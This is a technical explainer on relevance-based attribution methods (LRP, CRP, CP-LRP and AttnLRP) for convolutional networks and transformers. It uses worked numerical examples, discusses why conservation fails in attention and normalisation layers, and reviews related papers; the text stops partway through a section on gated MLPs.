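# Relevance-based concept decomposition in transformers and language models

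## Concept relevance propagation in convolutional networks

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It divides the network's output score among units inside the network, treats each unit as a detector of a concept such as fur, a red spot or a row of buttons, and traces each unit's contribution back to parts of the input. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced CRP for convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognising images. CRP extends an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and uses the same arithmetic and assumptions.

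A neural network computes in layers. Each unit multiplies the activations (output values) of the units below it by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one score per class, such as "dog" or "laptop". In a convolutional network, the weights are grouped into small filters. Each filter applies the same weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of activations called a channel. VGG-16, the network used in most of the experiments below, has 512 channels in each of its last convolutional layers.

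Before CRP, researchers mostly explained convolutional networks with either heatmaps or image galleries. A heatmap over the pixels marks where the evidence for a class lies, while a gallery of images that strongly activate a chosen unit suggests what the unit responds to. Achtibat and colleagues computed heatmaps for several bird species and found that these almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species. A viewer cannot tell from this whether the shape of the beak or the colour of the eye decided the prediction. Galleries are also limited, because they do not show whether the unit played any role in a particular prediction.

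### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to write a classifier's output as a sum of scores, one per pixel. Their method starts at the output, whose relevance is simply the score itself, and works backward. Suppose unit i feeds unit j in the next layer. During the prediction, i sends j the amount zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, its activation times the connecting weight, and j adds up everything it receives to get zⱼ. On the way back, j hands down its relevance Rⱼ in the same proportions:

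Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The relevance of unit i is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the units it feeds, Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ. Relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged. Because the fractions zᵢⱼ / zⱼ add up to one, the relevance in every layer sums to the output score, a property called conservation. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it.

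A toy network with three input pixels, A, B and C, and two hidden units, "fur" and "eye", gives the class "dog" a score of 3. Fur contributes 2 and eye contributes 1, so fur receives relevance (2/3) · 3 = 2 and eye receives (1/3) · 3 = 1. Fur's 2 comes from pixels A (1.5) and B (0.5), and eye's 1 comes from pixels C (1.5) and B (−0.5). Propagating relevance back one more step gives A a relevance of 1.5, B a relevance of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and C a relevance of 1.5, which still add up to 3.

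Pixel B supported one hidden unit and worked against the other, and the two effects cancelled, so pixel B appears irrelevant in that heatmap. CRP is designed to separate effects that overlap in this way.

Conservation alone does not pin down an explanation, as Bach and colleagues themselves pointed out. Their counterexample shares out the output in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The scores add up correctly, yet every input ends up with the same sign, as if nothing in the image ever counted against the class. LRP is for this reason a family of rules:

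- The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator, so that the fraction does not explode when zⱼ is close to zero.
- The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions.
- The z⁺-rule keeps only the positive contributions.
- The flat rule ignores weights and activations and spreads relevance evenly over all connected inputs.

In the toy network, the z⁺-rule would send all of eye's relevance to pixel C, giving 1.5 to A, 0.5 to B and 1 to C. This changes how the relevance is distributed across the pixels but not its total.

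Achtibat and colleagues use the ε-rule in the fully connected layers near the output, the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers and the flat rule in the first layer. They mix rules because in ReLU networks the ε-rule comes very close to gradient × input (each value multiplied by the output's gradient with respect to it), and gradients become noisy in very deep networks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, such mixtures match a model's behaviour better than any single rule does, but some rules can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. The flat rule is probably one of these, since it ignores the weights.

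### The mask in the backward pass

An ordinary class heatmap already involves a mask. The backward pass starts from the "dog" score alone, with all other class scores set to zero, because otherwise the map would mix the evidence for every class. CRP repeats the trick inside the network. At a chosen layer it keeps the relevance of the chosen channels, sets the rest to zero, and lets LRP carry on down to the pixels:

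Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ · Rⱼ

The factor mⱼ is 1 if unit j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 if it does not. The heatmap that comes out is a conditional relevance map. In the toy network, under the basic rule, the maps look like this:

| Relevance allowed through | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fur" only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| "eye" only | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| both (ordinary LRP) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

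Summing a conditional map over the pixels gives the concept's share of the prediction, which is two-thirds for fur. This is valid because relevance is conserved, so fur's relevance is 2 both at the hidden unit and when summed over the pixels. The conditional maps also separate pixel B's two roles.

In a convolutional layer, the mask selects a whole channel at all positions. A mask that selects two channels in the same layer lets through relevance that flows through either channel, while masks in two different layers let through only relevance that flows through the selected channels in both layers.

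Achtibat and colleagues' example image of a dog shows why it is useful to sum each channel's relevance over the image. The eye is brightest in the ordinary heatmap, but the fur channel has more total relevance than the eye channel. The eye looks stronger because its smaller total is concentrated in far fewer pixels.

Summing each channel's relevance over part of an image ranks the concepts in that part. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the channels for a red spot and black eyes are the most relevant at the head, and two channels for dots are the most relevant on the upper body. The dotted texture is the most relevant overall. The same sums also work between layers. In a picture of a bee-eater, a channel that the researchers labelled "animal on branch" drew its relevance from lower channels, including those for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

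In one late layer of VGG-16, a person could cover 95% of the positive relevance by inspecting the 100 most relevant of the 512 channels, averaged over 250 images. Switching off only the 20 most relevant channels cut the network's confidence by 95%, while switching off hundreds of the least relevant left it confident. This is good evidence that the ranking reflects what the prediction depends on, at least in this network. Computing conditional maps for all 512 channels took only 8 seconds on a single graphics card.

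The method can also be applied to data other than images. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a convolutional network for DNA. Masking all channels but one produces a map of the bases that contribute to the score for a given cell type through that channel. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes neuron importance scores with the same software.

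### Finding out what a channel encodes

A conditional map shows where a channel contributes, but not what it encodes. To show what it encodes, CRP uses reference samples, which are images from a dataset. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute that developed the method, describes a workflow that collects these images once in a preparatory step, then runs a backward pass for each prediction a user wants to examine.

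Activation maximisation, the older way to choose reference samples, runs a dataset through the network and keeps the images that activate a channel most, measured by either the sum over all positions or the single strongest position. Achtibat and colleagues propose relevance maximisation, which instead ranks the images by how much relevance the channel receives for a class.

The two rankings can differ because relevance also depends on how later units use an activation. For example, a later unit might compute ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), with w₁ positive and w₂ negative. If an image makes both x₁ and x₂ very high, the sum may still be below zero. The ReLU then outputs zero, and neither x₁ nor x₂ gets any relevance through this unit. In a ResNet, another convolutional design, the correlation between average activation and average relevance was only 0.11 across the units of a single channel (one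 for each position of the filter).

Four channels in a late layer of VGG-16 respond to buttons and keys. On a photograph of a remote control, they are active in partly the same places and might pass for a single concept, but their relevance differs. For the class "remote control", the two channels whose reference samples show round buttons receive positive relevance, and the channel for keyboard layouts receives negative relevance. On a laptop, the signs nearly reverse, so that the keyboard channel supports the prediction and the round-button channels count against it. The remaining channel, which responds to both round and angular buttons, is active in both cases but receives little or no relevance. It is relevant to a different class, "typewriter keyboard".

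Relevance maximisation can also reveal flaws in a dataset. The images that most strongly activate one VGG-16 channel show spider webs and whiskers, which suggests that the channel detects thin white lines. The images for which the channel is most relevant mostly show lettering. This lettering comes from watermarks on photographs of safes, mops, can openers and several other classes in the ImageNet dataset, and the network had learned to use it as a clue. When the researchers set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero on a picture of a safe, the network still recognised the safe, so the watermark had helped but was not decisive.

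Ranking images by relevance has its own bias. Relevance is computed from the output score, so the top-ranked images tend to be ones the network classifies with confidence, and errors in the LRP rules affect which images are chosen. But Achtibat and colleagues report more overlap between the image sets chosen by sum and by maximum when they use relevance instead of activation, so relevance is the more stable criterion. They concede that it is harder to measure whether its images convey the concept better, and they suggest looking at both the relevance and activation sets.

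### The 2022 user study

To test whether people can use such explanations, Achtibat and colleagues fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks on images with a thick black border. For one network, the border appeared only on training images from 30 classes, which encouraged the network to rely on it as a shortcut. For the other, the border appeared on every image and so carried no information about the class. The researchers then picked test images for which they knew whether each network relied on the border. Cropping out the border lowered the first network's class score by 31% on average and changed the second's by 0.3%.

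They recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and split them into five groups of 25. Each group saw explanations from only one method: CRP with reference samples, plain LRP, Grad-CAM (a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer), integrated gradients (which averages gradients over many steps) or SHAP (which hides patches of the image in many combinations). Each participant looked at 14 images and judged whether the border had affected the prediction.

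| Method | Border mattered, answered yes | Border did not matter, answered no | Accuracy | Rated clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.7% | 64.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% | 70.7% |

SHAP and LRP fell in between, with accuracies of 58.3% and 56.6%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the integrated-gradients group learned almost nothing from its heatmaps. It was also the most confident group. The CRP group still attributed the prediction to the border in about 27% of the cases where the border had played no part. Participants gave CRP the lowest rating for clarity, though the difference from Grad-CAM was within the margin of error. The researchers attributed the low rating to the amount of material participants had to take in.

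CRP's lead in accuracy is large, but its source is uncertain. The CRP group saw four concepts per image, each with a suggested text label. MILAN, an automatic captioning system, wrote the labels, and the researchers revised them where they thought it necessary. If a label mentions a black edge, the viewer hardly needs the heatmap. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of splitting the relevance from the effect of the labels. Participants also knew in advance which flaw to look for, whereas someone auditing a real model usually does not.

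*LLEXICORP* (2025) uses a language model to turn CRP's output into a short text for ordinary users, and 21 volunteers rated the results for eight images.

### What the method takes for granted

CRP as described treats each channel as one concept. Achtibat and colleagues adopt this for simplicity and acknowledge that it will not hold in general. One of their VGG-16 channels, for example, responds both to cars and to coarse patterns such as a reptile's scales. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) searches for such channels systematically. It takes every channel that is relevant to two or more classes as a candidate, then checks which channels in the layer below feed it for each class. A single concept is also sometimes spread over several channels. The mask can handle this because it accepts any set of channels, but the user has to know which ones belong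 together. In a transformer, the user also has to choose what to treat as a unit, and single neurons are only one option.

Treating a whole channel as a single unit also depends on the sliding filter. The filter applies the same weights at every position, so the channel measures the same pattern across the image, and its relevance can be meaningfully summed over positions.

A conditional sum is a share of the total relevance only if relevance is conserved. How relevance is distributed also depends on how the network is implemented, so two networks that compute the same function can yield different maps. Practitioners therefore restructure the model first, for instance by merging batch normalisation, a rescaling step that is fixed once training ends, into the neighbouring layer's weights.

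Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, object that methods like CRP are defined only as procedures (how to propagate, what to mask, when to stop), so nothing guarantees that scores from different layers are comparable. They first define relevance for complete paths through the network, with a total of one, and then score each unit by summing the relevance of the paths through it. Comparability matters in networks such as ResNets, where some connections skip layers. Achtibat and colleagues found about 52% of the relevance in one layer of a ResNet and 0.6% in another, because most of it had bypassed the second layer. A channel with a large share of the relevance in that second layer may still contribute very little to the network's output.

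### The parts of a transformer

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, differ from convolutional networks at nearly every point where LRP's rules apply. A transformer processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and usually small square patches of the image in a vision transformer. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates this vector, called the residual stream, step by step. Each block of the model computes a result from the stream and adds it back, so every block has a shortcut around it. There are two kinds of block, attention and MLP, which alternate in most models.

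Attention moves information between tokens. The model uses three learned weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. Loosely, the query represents the information relevant to a token, and the key represents the information the token contains. To update a token, the model multiplies its query with the key of each token it can attend to, which gives one score per token. (In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.) The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which produces positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the weighted average of the values. A block runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. Unlike a convolutional filter, which multiplies activations by fixed weights, attention multiplies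 activations by other activations, and LRP's basic rule does not specify how to divide relevance between the two.

The MLP block processes each token separately. One layer of weights expands the token's vector, often to about four times its length, a nonlinear function is applied to each entry, and a second layer shrinks the vector back to its original length. The entries after the nonlinearity are the MLP neurons. They are the closest equivalent to convolutional channels, because the same weights apply at every token position.

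Normalisation keeps activations in a workable range. The usual form, layer normalisation, subtracts the activation vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies by learned factors, usually before each block. The divisor changes with every input, so it can't be merged into the weights as it can in batch normalisation.

After the last block, a language model converts the final token's vector into a score for each possible next token. The score of a chosen next token then replaces the "dog" score as the quantity to explain.

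## Why the rules break in attention, normalisation and residual connections

LRP's basic rule divides relevance among the inputs to a weighted sum with fixed weights. A transformer's MLP blocks contain many such sums, but the rule does not cover normalisation, products of activations or the softmax. It does apply to the residual stream, which is an ordinary sum, but the terms of that sum sometimes almost cancel.

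Gradient × input offers a way through, because it works for any differentiable operation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, rewrote it as a propagation rule, in which output yⱼ of a component sends input xᵢ the amount

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ / yⱼ) · Rⱼ

The derivative of a weighted sum with respect to each input is that input's weight, which gives LRP's basic rule. Comparing the total relevance on the two sides of each component showed that layer normalisation and attention heads both failed to conserve it.

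### Normalisation

Layer normalisation computes yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the entries and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero (it has nothing to do with the ε-rule). Ali and colleagues derived how much relevance survives the backward step:

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var / (ε + Var)) · Σᵢ R(yᵢ)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the factor in brackets is about one millionth, so a total relevance of 10 above the normalisation becomes about 0.00001 below it.

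Normalisation removes the scale of its input. Doubling every entry of the vector also doubles its standard deviation, so the output hardly changes. The sum of gradient × input measures how the score responds when all entries grow in proportion, so it is near zero.

The scores assigned to individual inputs need not be small, even when they add up to zero. For example, layer normalisation turns the vector (1, 0, −1) into (1.22, 0, −1.22). If the output to explain is the first entry, 1.22, gradient × input assigns 0.20, 0 and −0.20 to the three inputs. These scores correctly describe how the output would react to a small change in each input, but they are not shares of 1.22 because they add up to zero.

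RMSNorm, a variant common in newer language models, skips subtracting the mean but still divides by the vector's size, so it has the same problem. Most language models also normalise the residual stream just before they compute the scores for the next token. No residual connection bypasses this step, so the collapse affects all the relevance at the start of the backward pass. The usual fix is to treat the divisor as a constant.

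### Products of activations

The ε-rule assigns too much relevance when a unit multiplies two activations. Suppose the unit computes 2 × 3 = 6 and has a relevance of 6. If the 3 is treated as the weight, the 2 is the only input and receives all 6, and vice versa. Applying the rule to both factors therefore assigns a total relevance of 12. Gradient × input gives the same result, since the derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor.

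*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) proves that this doubling also holds for whole matrix products, whereas addition conserves relevance. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to the ε-rule with its stabiliser and to the z⁺-rule.

An attention head contains two such products: queries times keys give the scores, and attention weights times values give the output. If the softmax between them passed relevance on unchanged, one unit of relevance at the output would become three, one each for the values, queries and keys. Dividing by three at the end would correct this only if all relevance tripled, but relevance that follows the residual connection around the block does not grow. Inputs would therefore seem too important when their relevance came through attention rather than around it.

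### The attention head as a whole

Under gradient × input, the softmax does change the relevance on its way to the queries and keys. Ali and colleagues worked out the balance for a complete head. They write its output for token j as yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ, where the xᵢ are the vectors of the tokens it attends to and the pᵢⱼ are the attention weights. (They leave out the value matrix, which is an ordinary linear layer.) The weights come from scores qᵢⱼ, which depend on xᵢ and on the vector x′ⱼ of the token doing the attending. With f as the model's output score, the balance is

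Σᵢ R(xᵢ) + Σⱼ R(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ

The last term is the error. The covariance, weighted by attention, measures whether tokens with higher scores also have systematically different vectors. The gradient restricts this to differences that affect the model's output. Ali and colleagues state the equation for scores and vectors that average zero, but the general form in their appendix reduces to the same expression because subtracting one of the two averages is enough to produce a covariance.

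The error is rarely zero because the model computes a token's score from that token's own vector. It is zero if the head gives every token the same score, or if the tokens differ only in ways that don't affect the output. A head that attends to particular tokens because of their content usually violates conservation, and these are often the heads a user most wants to understand.

A head with one-number vectors shows the size of the effect. Token A has the value 2, token B has the value 0, and the attending token has the value 1. Let the score be half the product of the two values involved, so that A scores 1 and B scores 0. The softmax weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73 · 2 = 1.46. Gradient × input distributes more than that:

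| Recipient | Route | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | as a value | 1.46 |
| Token A | through its score | 0.39 |
| Attending token | through A's score | 0.39 |
| Token B | any | 0 |
| Total | | 2.25 |

The covariance here is 0.39, and it appears twice because, as described above, each score is a product. If the head had given more weight to tokens with smaller values, the covariance would be negative and the total would be less than the output. Across a whole model, some heads therefore get too much relevance and others too little.

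Ali and colleagues also tested two trained models, one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and a small graph transformer that recognises handwritten digits. For each example, they compared the output score with the sum of gradient × input over the model's input. The two did not match in either model, and for the digits they were almost anticorrelated, so higher outputs tended to come with lower sums. With repaired rules for attention and normalisation, the sums followed the output closely. The remaining gaps probably came from bias terms, the learned constants that linear layers add.

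A ranking of input tokens might still be useful when the total relevance is wrong. The error is a bigger problem for CRP, because the share of relevance it assigns to each concept depends on conservation.

### The softmax

If all N tokens have a score of zero, the softmax gives each a weight of 1/N. LRP treats an input of zero as contributing nothing, so it cannot attribute these weights to any of the scores. A bias in a linear layer also adds output that no input accounts for, and Bach and colleagues treated it as an extra unit that receives a share of the relevance.

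A constant part is also present when the scores are not zero. Achtibat and colleagues approximate the softmax near the actual scores by a linear function plus a constant. In the earlier example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the linear part accounts for only 42% of the first token's weight and the constant for the other 58%.

To conserve relevance strictly, a method has to reassign the constant's share. It can spread the share evenly over all the scores, or it can ignore the softmax and pass each weight's relevance straight to the matching score. Either way, a score of almost zero can receive substantial relevance.

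The ε-rule can fail when it propagates relevance from an attention score back to the query and key entries. The score is a sum of products of these entries, and the rule divides by that sum. Suppose a score of 0.001 is the sum of 2 and −1.999 and has received a relevance of 0.5. The two parts then get 0.5 · 2 / 0.001 = 1,000 and 0.5 · (−1.999) / 0.001 = −999.5. They still add up to 0.5, so conservation holds, but the individual values are useless, and every layer below can magnify them again. This does not happen in an ordinary linear layer, because a unit with almost no activation contributes almost nothing to the next layer and so receives almost no relevance.

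A method can also drop the constant and divide up only the linear part, but then signs can flip. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the third token's weight is 0.09, but its linear part is −0.14. The first two tokens' scores lower this weight, so their contributions are negative. Dividing those contributions by the negative total makes both shares positive, as if the scores had raised the weight.

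Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated the instability on LLaMA 2-7b, an open language model with seven billion parameters. The model read a passage from the Wikipedia article on Mount Everest and a question about how high the 1922 expedition had climbed. The researchers then explained its next token, the "3" after "reached 8,". They compared four ways of handling the softmax:

| Treatment of the softmax | Range of relevance values |
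|---|---|
| The constant absorbs its share (AttnLRP) | −4 to 4 |
| No relevance passes through the softmax (CP-LRP) | −4 to 4 |
| The constant's share is spread evenly over the scores | about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ |
| Each weight's relevance goes straight to its score | about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ |

The heatmaps from the two unstable versions looked like random noise. Both versions used AttnLRP's rules everywhere except at the softmax, so the noise came from how they handled the softmax. The test covered only one passage and one model, but the arithmetic behind the failure is general. The result also shows that conservation alone is a poor guide, because both failed versions were designed to conserve relevance strictly at the softmax.

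### Residual connections

When a block's output is added to the residual stream, LRP splits the relevance of each entry of the sum between the stream and the block in proportion to the values they contributed. If the stream contributed 7, the block contributed 3 and the sum has a relevance of 10, then 7 units of relevance bypass the block and 3 go into it, so a decomposition over the block's neurons covers only those 3 units.

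The other 7 units go to earlier blocks and the token's initial vector, and the next residual sum down divides them again. If every sum split 7 to 3, the last block would receive 30% of the relevance, the one before it 21% and the one before that 14.7%. A neuron's relevance therefore depends partly on how much relevance bypassed its block and how much the later blocks had already received. The ResNet described earlier showed the same effect.

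The two parts can also have opposite signs. If the stream carries 12 and the block adds −2, the shares are 120% and −20%, which is still sensible because the block reduced the sum. But when the parts nearly cancel, the shares become very large. Chefer and colleagues give the example of parts eᵃ and 1 − eᵃ, which always add up to 1. For a = 10 and a relevance of 1, the parts receive about 22,026 and −22,025. Chefer and colleagues see this as a particular danger in transformers, whose nonlinear functions, unlike the ReLU, can output negative values.

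Their remedy rescales the two parts so that each part's total is positive and proportional to the absolute size of its original share. Neither can then exceed the relevance of the sum. They use the same step to remove the doubling in matrix products. The rescaling keeps the numbers small, but it can give a part positive relevance for a result that the part reduced. In the example with 12 and −2, the block reduced the result but now gets 2/14 of the relevance, or about 14%.

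Researchers still disagree on how to divide relevance at these sums. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, object that existing methods treat the shortcut either implicitly or by a fixed convention. They calculate a new split for every image and every layer, by weighting the block's output and its input by the gradient and comparing their absolute sizes:

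share of the block = Σ|g · output| / (Σ|g · output| + Σ|g · input|)

Here g is the gradient, rescaled to even out differences between layers, and the sums run over all image patches and vector entries. The shortcut receives the rest. The objection applies to methods that always add the shortcut with the same weight, but LRP's proportional rule already varies with the input. Absolute values prevent explosions, but they also hide whether a block supported or opposed the prediction, much as Chefer and colleagues' rescaling does. Because one number sets the split for the whole layer, the split cannot vary between tokens, even though a block may change some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all.

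### Attempts from 2017 to 2021

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, applied LRP to a Chinese–English translation model. The model had attention but was a recurrent network, not a transformer, so they did not have to handle layer normalisation or a residual stream. When two activations were multiplied, they divided the relevance between the factors in proportion to their values. In 2 × 3 = 6, the 2 gets 2.4 and the 3 gets 3.6. This avoids doubling the relevance, but it gives extreme shares when the factors have opposite signs and similar sizes. For 2 × (−1.9), the shares are 2,000% and −1,900%. Ding and colleagues passed relevance through nonlinear functions unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues assume that this included the softmax, which would make the method unstable there.

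Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, applied these rules to transformers that translate from English. They wanted only to rank the attention heads, so they stopped the backward pass there and did not compute relevance for the input words. They also normalised the results within each layer, so the overall total did not matter. A few heads in each layer scored far higher than the rest, and many of these had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject. A separate pruning experiment supported the ranking. The researchers removed 38 of the 48 heads in the part of an English–Russian model that reads the source sentence, and translation quality fell by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. The heads with recognisable functions were the last to be removed.

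Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, carried relevance all the way to the input to measure how much a translation model relies on the source sentence and on the words it has already produced. They found that the source's share falls as the translation grows longer. For the softmax, layer normalisation and residual sums, they used a linear approximation and spread its constant term evenly over the inputs, one of the two treatments that later exploded on LLaMA 2-7b. They kept only positive contributions because heatmaps that included negative ones had not looked reasonable to them, but this hides any word that counted against the prediction. According to Achtibat and colleagues, the doubling in matrix products also remained. If so, the measured shares may partly reflect how much attention the relevance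 passed through on its way to each word.

Chefer and colleagues dealt with the doubling and with the exploding residual sums, but they too passed relevance straight through the softmax. They had found that when a picture contained objects of two classes, ordinary LRP produced nearly the same heatmap for both classes. Their own heatmaps separated the objects, but those heatmaps are not made from relevance alone. For each attention block, the method multiplies the relevance of the attention weights by their gradients, keeps the positive results, averages them over the heads and adds a fixed term for the residual connection. It then multiplies the resulting matrices from all the blocks together. The final scores apply to pairs of tokens and are no longer shares of the output, and the MLP neurons receive no scores.

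## Propagation rules for transformers: conservative propagation and AttnLRP

The two main sets of LRP rules for transformers differ in how they treat attention. Conservative propagation (CP-LRP), which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance passes through an attention head only via the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, also sends relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. Both methods handle linear layers, normalisation and activation functions in the same way, but they differ wherever the model multiplies one activation by another.

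### Conservative propagation

CP-LRP does not change the model's prediction, only the backward pass, where it treats the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers as constants.

With constant weights, an attention head is just a linear layer. Its output for token j is yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ, where pᵢⱼ is the weight on token i, and LRP's basic rule applies:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (pᵢⱼxᵢ / Σₖ pₖⱼxₖ) · R(yⱼ)

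The shares add up to one, so the head conserves relevance. Queries and keys influence the output only through the weights, so they receive no relevance.

In layer normalisation, subtracting the mean is already linear, and treating the divisor as a constant makes the division linear too. In the earlier example, where normalisation turns (1, 0, −1) into (1.22, 0, −1.22), the three inputs now receive relevances of 0.816, 0 and 0.408 for the first output, which add up to 1.22 instead of zero. The third input gets positive relevance because its negative value lowers the mean, and a lower mean raises the first output.

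Researchers don't have to program these rules explicitly. PyTorch, the library researchers use to build most of these models, has a "detach" command that makes it treat a number as a constant when it computes gradients. Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights and the divisors, then run ordinary gradient × input. This takes no longer than gradient × input on the unmodified model, and usually less time, because PyTorch computes gradients along fewer paths.

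Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, trace the treatment of products back to recurrent networks, where researchers called it "signal-take-all" because it assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the factor that scales it. They also point out that the first implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, leaving out the activation functions in the MLP blocks. Ranking MLP neurons requires an implementation for the complete transformer, and to their knowledge the first one appeared in 2023.

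### The rules of AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues extend the approximation described earlier for the softmax to every operation, replacing each one, near a chosen reference point, with a linear function plus a constant:

fⱼ(x) ≈ Σᵢ Jⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ

Here Jⱼᵢ is the derivative of output j with respect to input i, and bⱼ is the part of fⱼ(x) that the linear terms leave out. Input i receives the share Jⱼᵢxᵢ / fⱼ(x) of output j's relevance, and bⱼ absorbs the share bⱼ / fⱼ(x).

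**Linear layers.** The derivatives are the layer's weights, which gives the ε-rule. The layer's learned bias absorbs its own share.

**Activation functions.** Transformers mostly use GELU or SiLU, which are smooth functions similar to ReLU. Each takes one number and returns one number, so relevance doesn't have to be divided among several inputs, and the identity rule passes all of it through unchanged.

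**Normalisation.** To avoid the collapse described earlier, Achtibat and colleagues use zero as the reference point instead of the actual activations. At zero, each output of the division depends only on its own input, so the identity rule applies again. In practice this is the same as CP-LRP's constant divisor, so the derivation justifies a rule that began as a practical fix.

**Products.** When an operation multiplies N numbers, each factor receives 1/N of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. In 2 × 3 = 6, with both factors starting at zero, the first factor added contributes nothing because the product is still zero, and the second contributes the full 6. Averaged over both orders, each factor contributes 3.

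A matrix product is a sum of such products. The ε-rule divides the relevance among the terms of the sum, and the equal split then halves each term's share. If Aⱼᵢ is token j's attention weight on token i, Vᵢₚ is entry p of token i's value and Oⱼₚ is the head's output, the weight receives

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

The formula for the value is the same except that the sum runs over the attending tokens j. The factor of 2 removes the doubling that the older rules produced. The same rule also splits the relevance of each attention score between the query and the key.

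**Softmax.** Raising the score xᵢ raises that token's weight sᵢ at a rate of sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) and lowers every other weight sⱼ at a rate of sᵢsⱼ. Putting these derivatives into the general formula and adding up the results gives

Rᵢ = xᵢ (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where R′ⱼ is the relevance that has arrived at weight j. The expression in brackets compares the relevance of a token's weight with the share it would get if relevance simply followed the size of the weights. If all the tokens have identical values, the two are equal and every score gets zero, as it should, because it then makes no difference where the head attends.

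The constant term absorbs the remaining relevance. Achtibat and colleagues count this relevance as preserved, as they do relevance absorbed by a bias, but none of it reaches an input. Arras and colleagues prove that the softmax rule is equivalent to gradient × input, so AttnLRP uses the ordinary gradient for the softmax.

### One attention head under both methods

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores of 2 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.881 and 0.119. The values are 1 and −1, so the output is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762, and its relevance is also 0.762.

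CP-LRP assigns each value its full contribution to the output, 0.881 and −0.119. AttnLRP assigns half of each contribution to the values and the other half, 0.381 in total, to the weights. Of that 0.381, the first score receives 2 · (0.4404 − 0.8808 · 0.3808) = 0.210, the second receives nothing because it is zero, and the remaining 0.171 goes to the constant.

| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
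| First value | 0.881 | 0.440 |
| Second value | −0.119 | −0.060 |
| First score | none | 0.210 |
| Second score | none | 0 |
| Constant in the softmax | none | 0.171 |
| Total (before rounding) | 0.762 | 0.762 |

AttnLRP then splits the first score's 0.210 equally between the query and the first token's key, 0.105 each.

The constant absorbs 22% of the head's relevance here, but the share depends on the scores. With scores of 10 and 0, the first token gets practically all the attention. The values and the weights still receive about 0.5 each, but less than 0.001 reaches the scores, because small changes in them no longer affect the weights. The constant absorbs almost half of the relevance, and the better the query and key match, the less relevance they receive. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax blocks relevance when it saturates. They consider the problem limited within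 attention, since the values still carry their half. They are more concerned about a softmax at the model's final output, where no values carry relevance, so they start the backward pass from the raw score instead of the probability.

### Gates and expert routing

Products also occur outside attention. Instead of the simple MLP block described earlier, LLaMA 2 and many other language models use a gated version, which expands the token's vector twice and multiplies the results entry by entry:

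SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x

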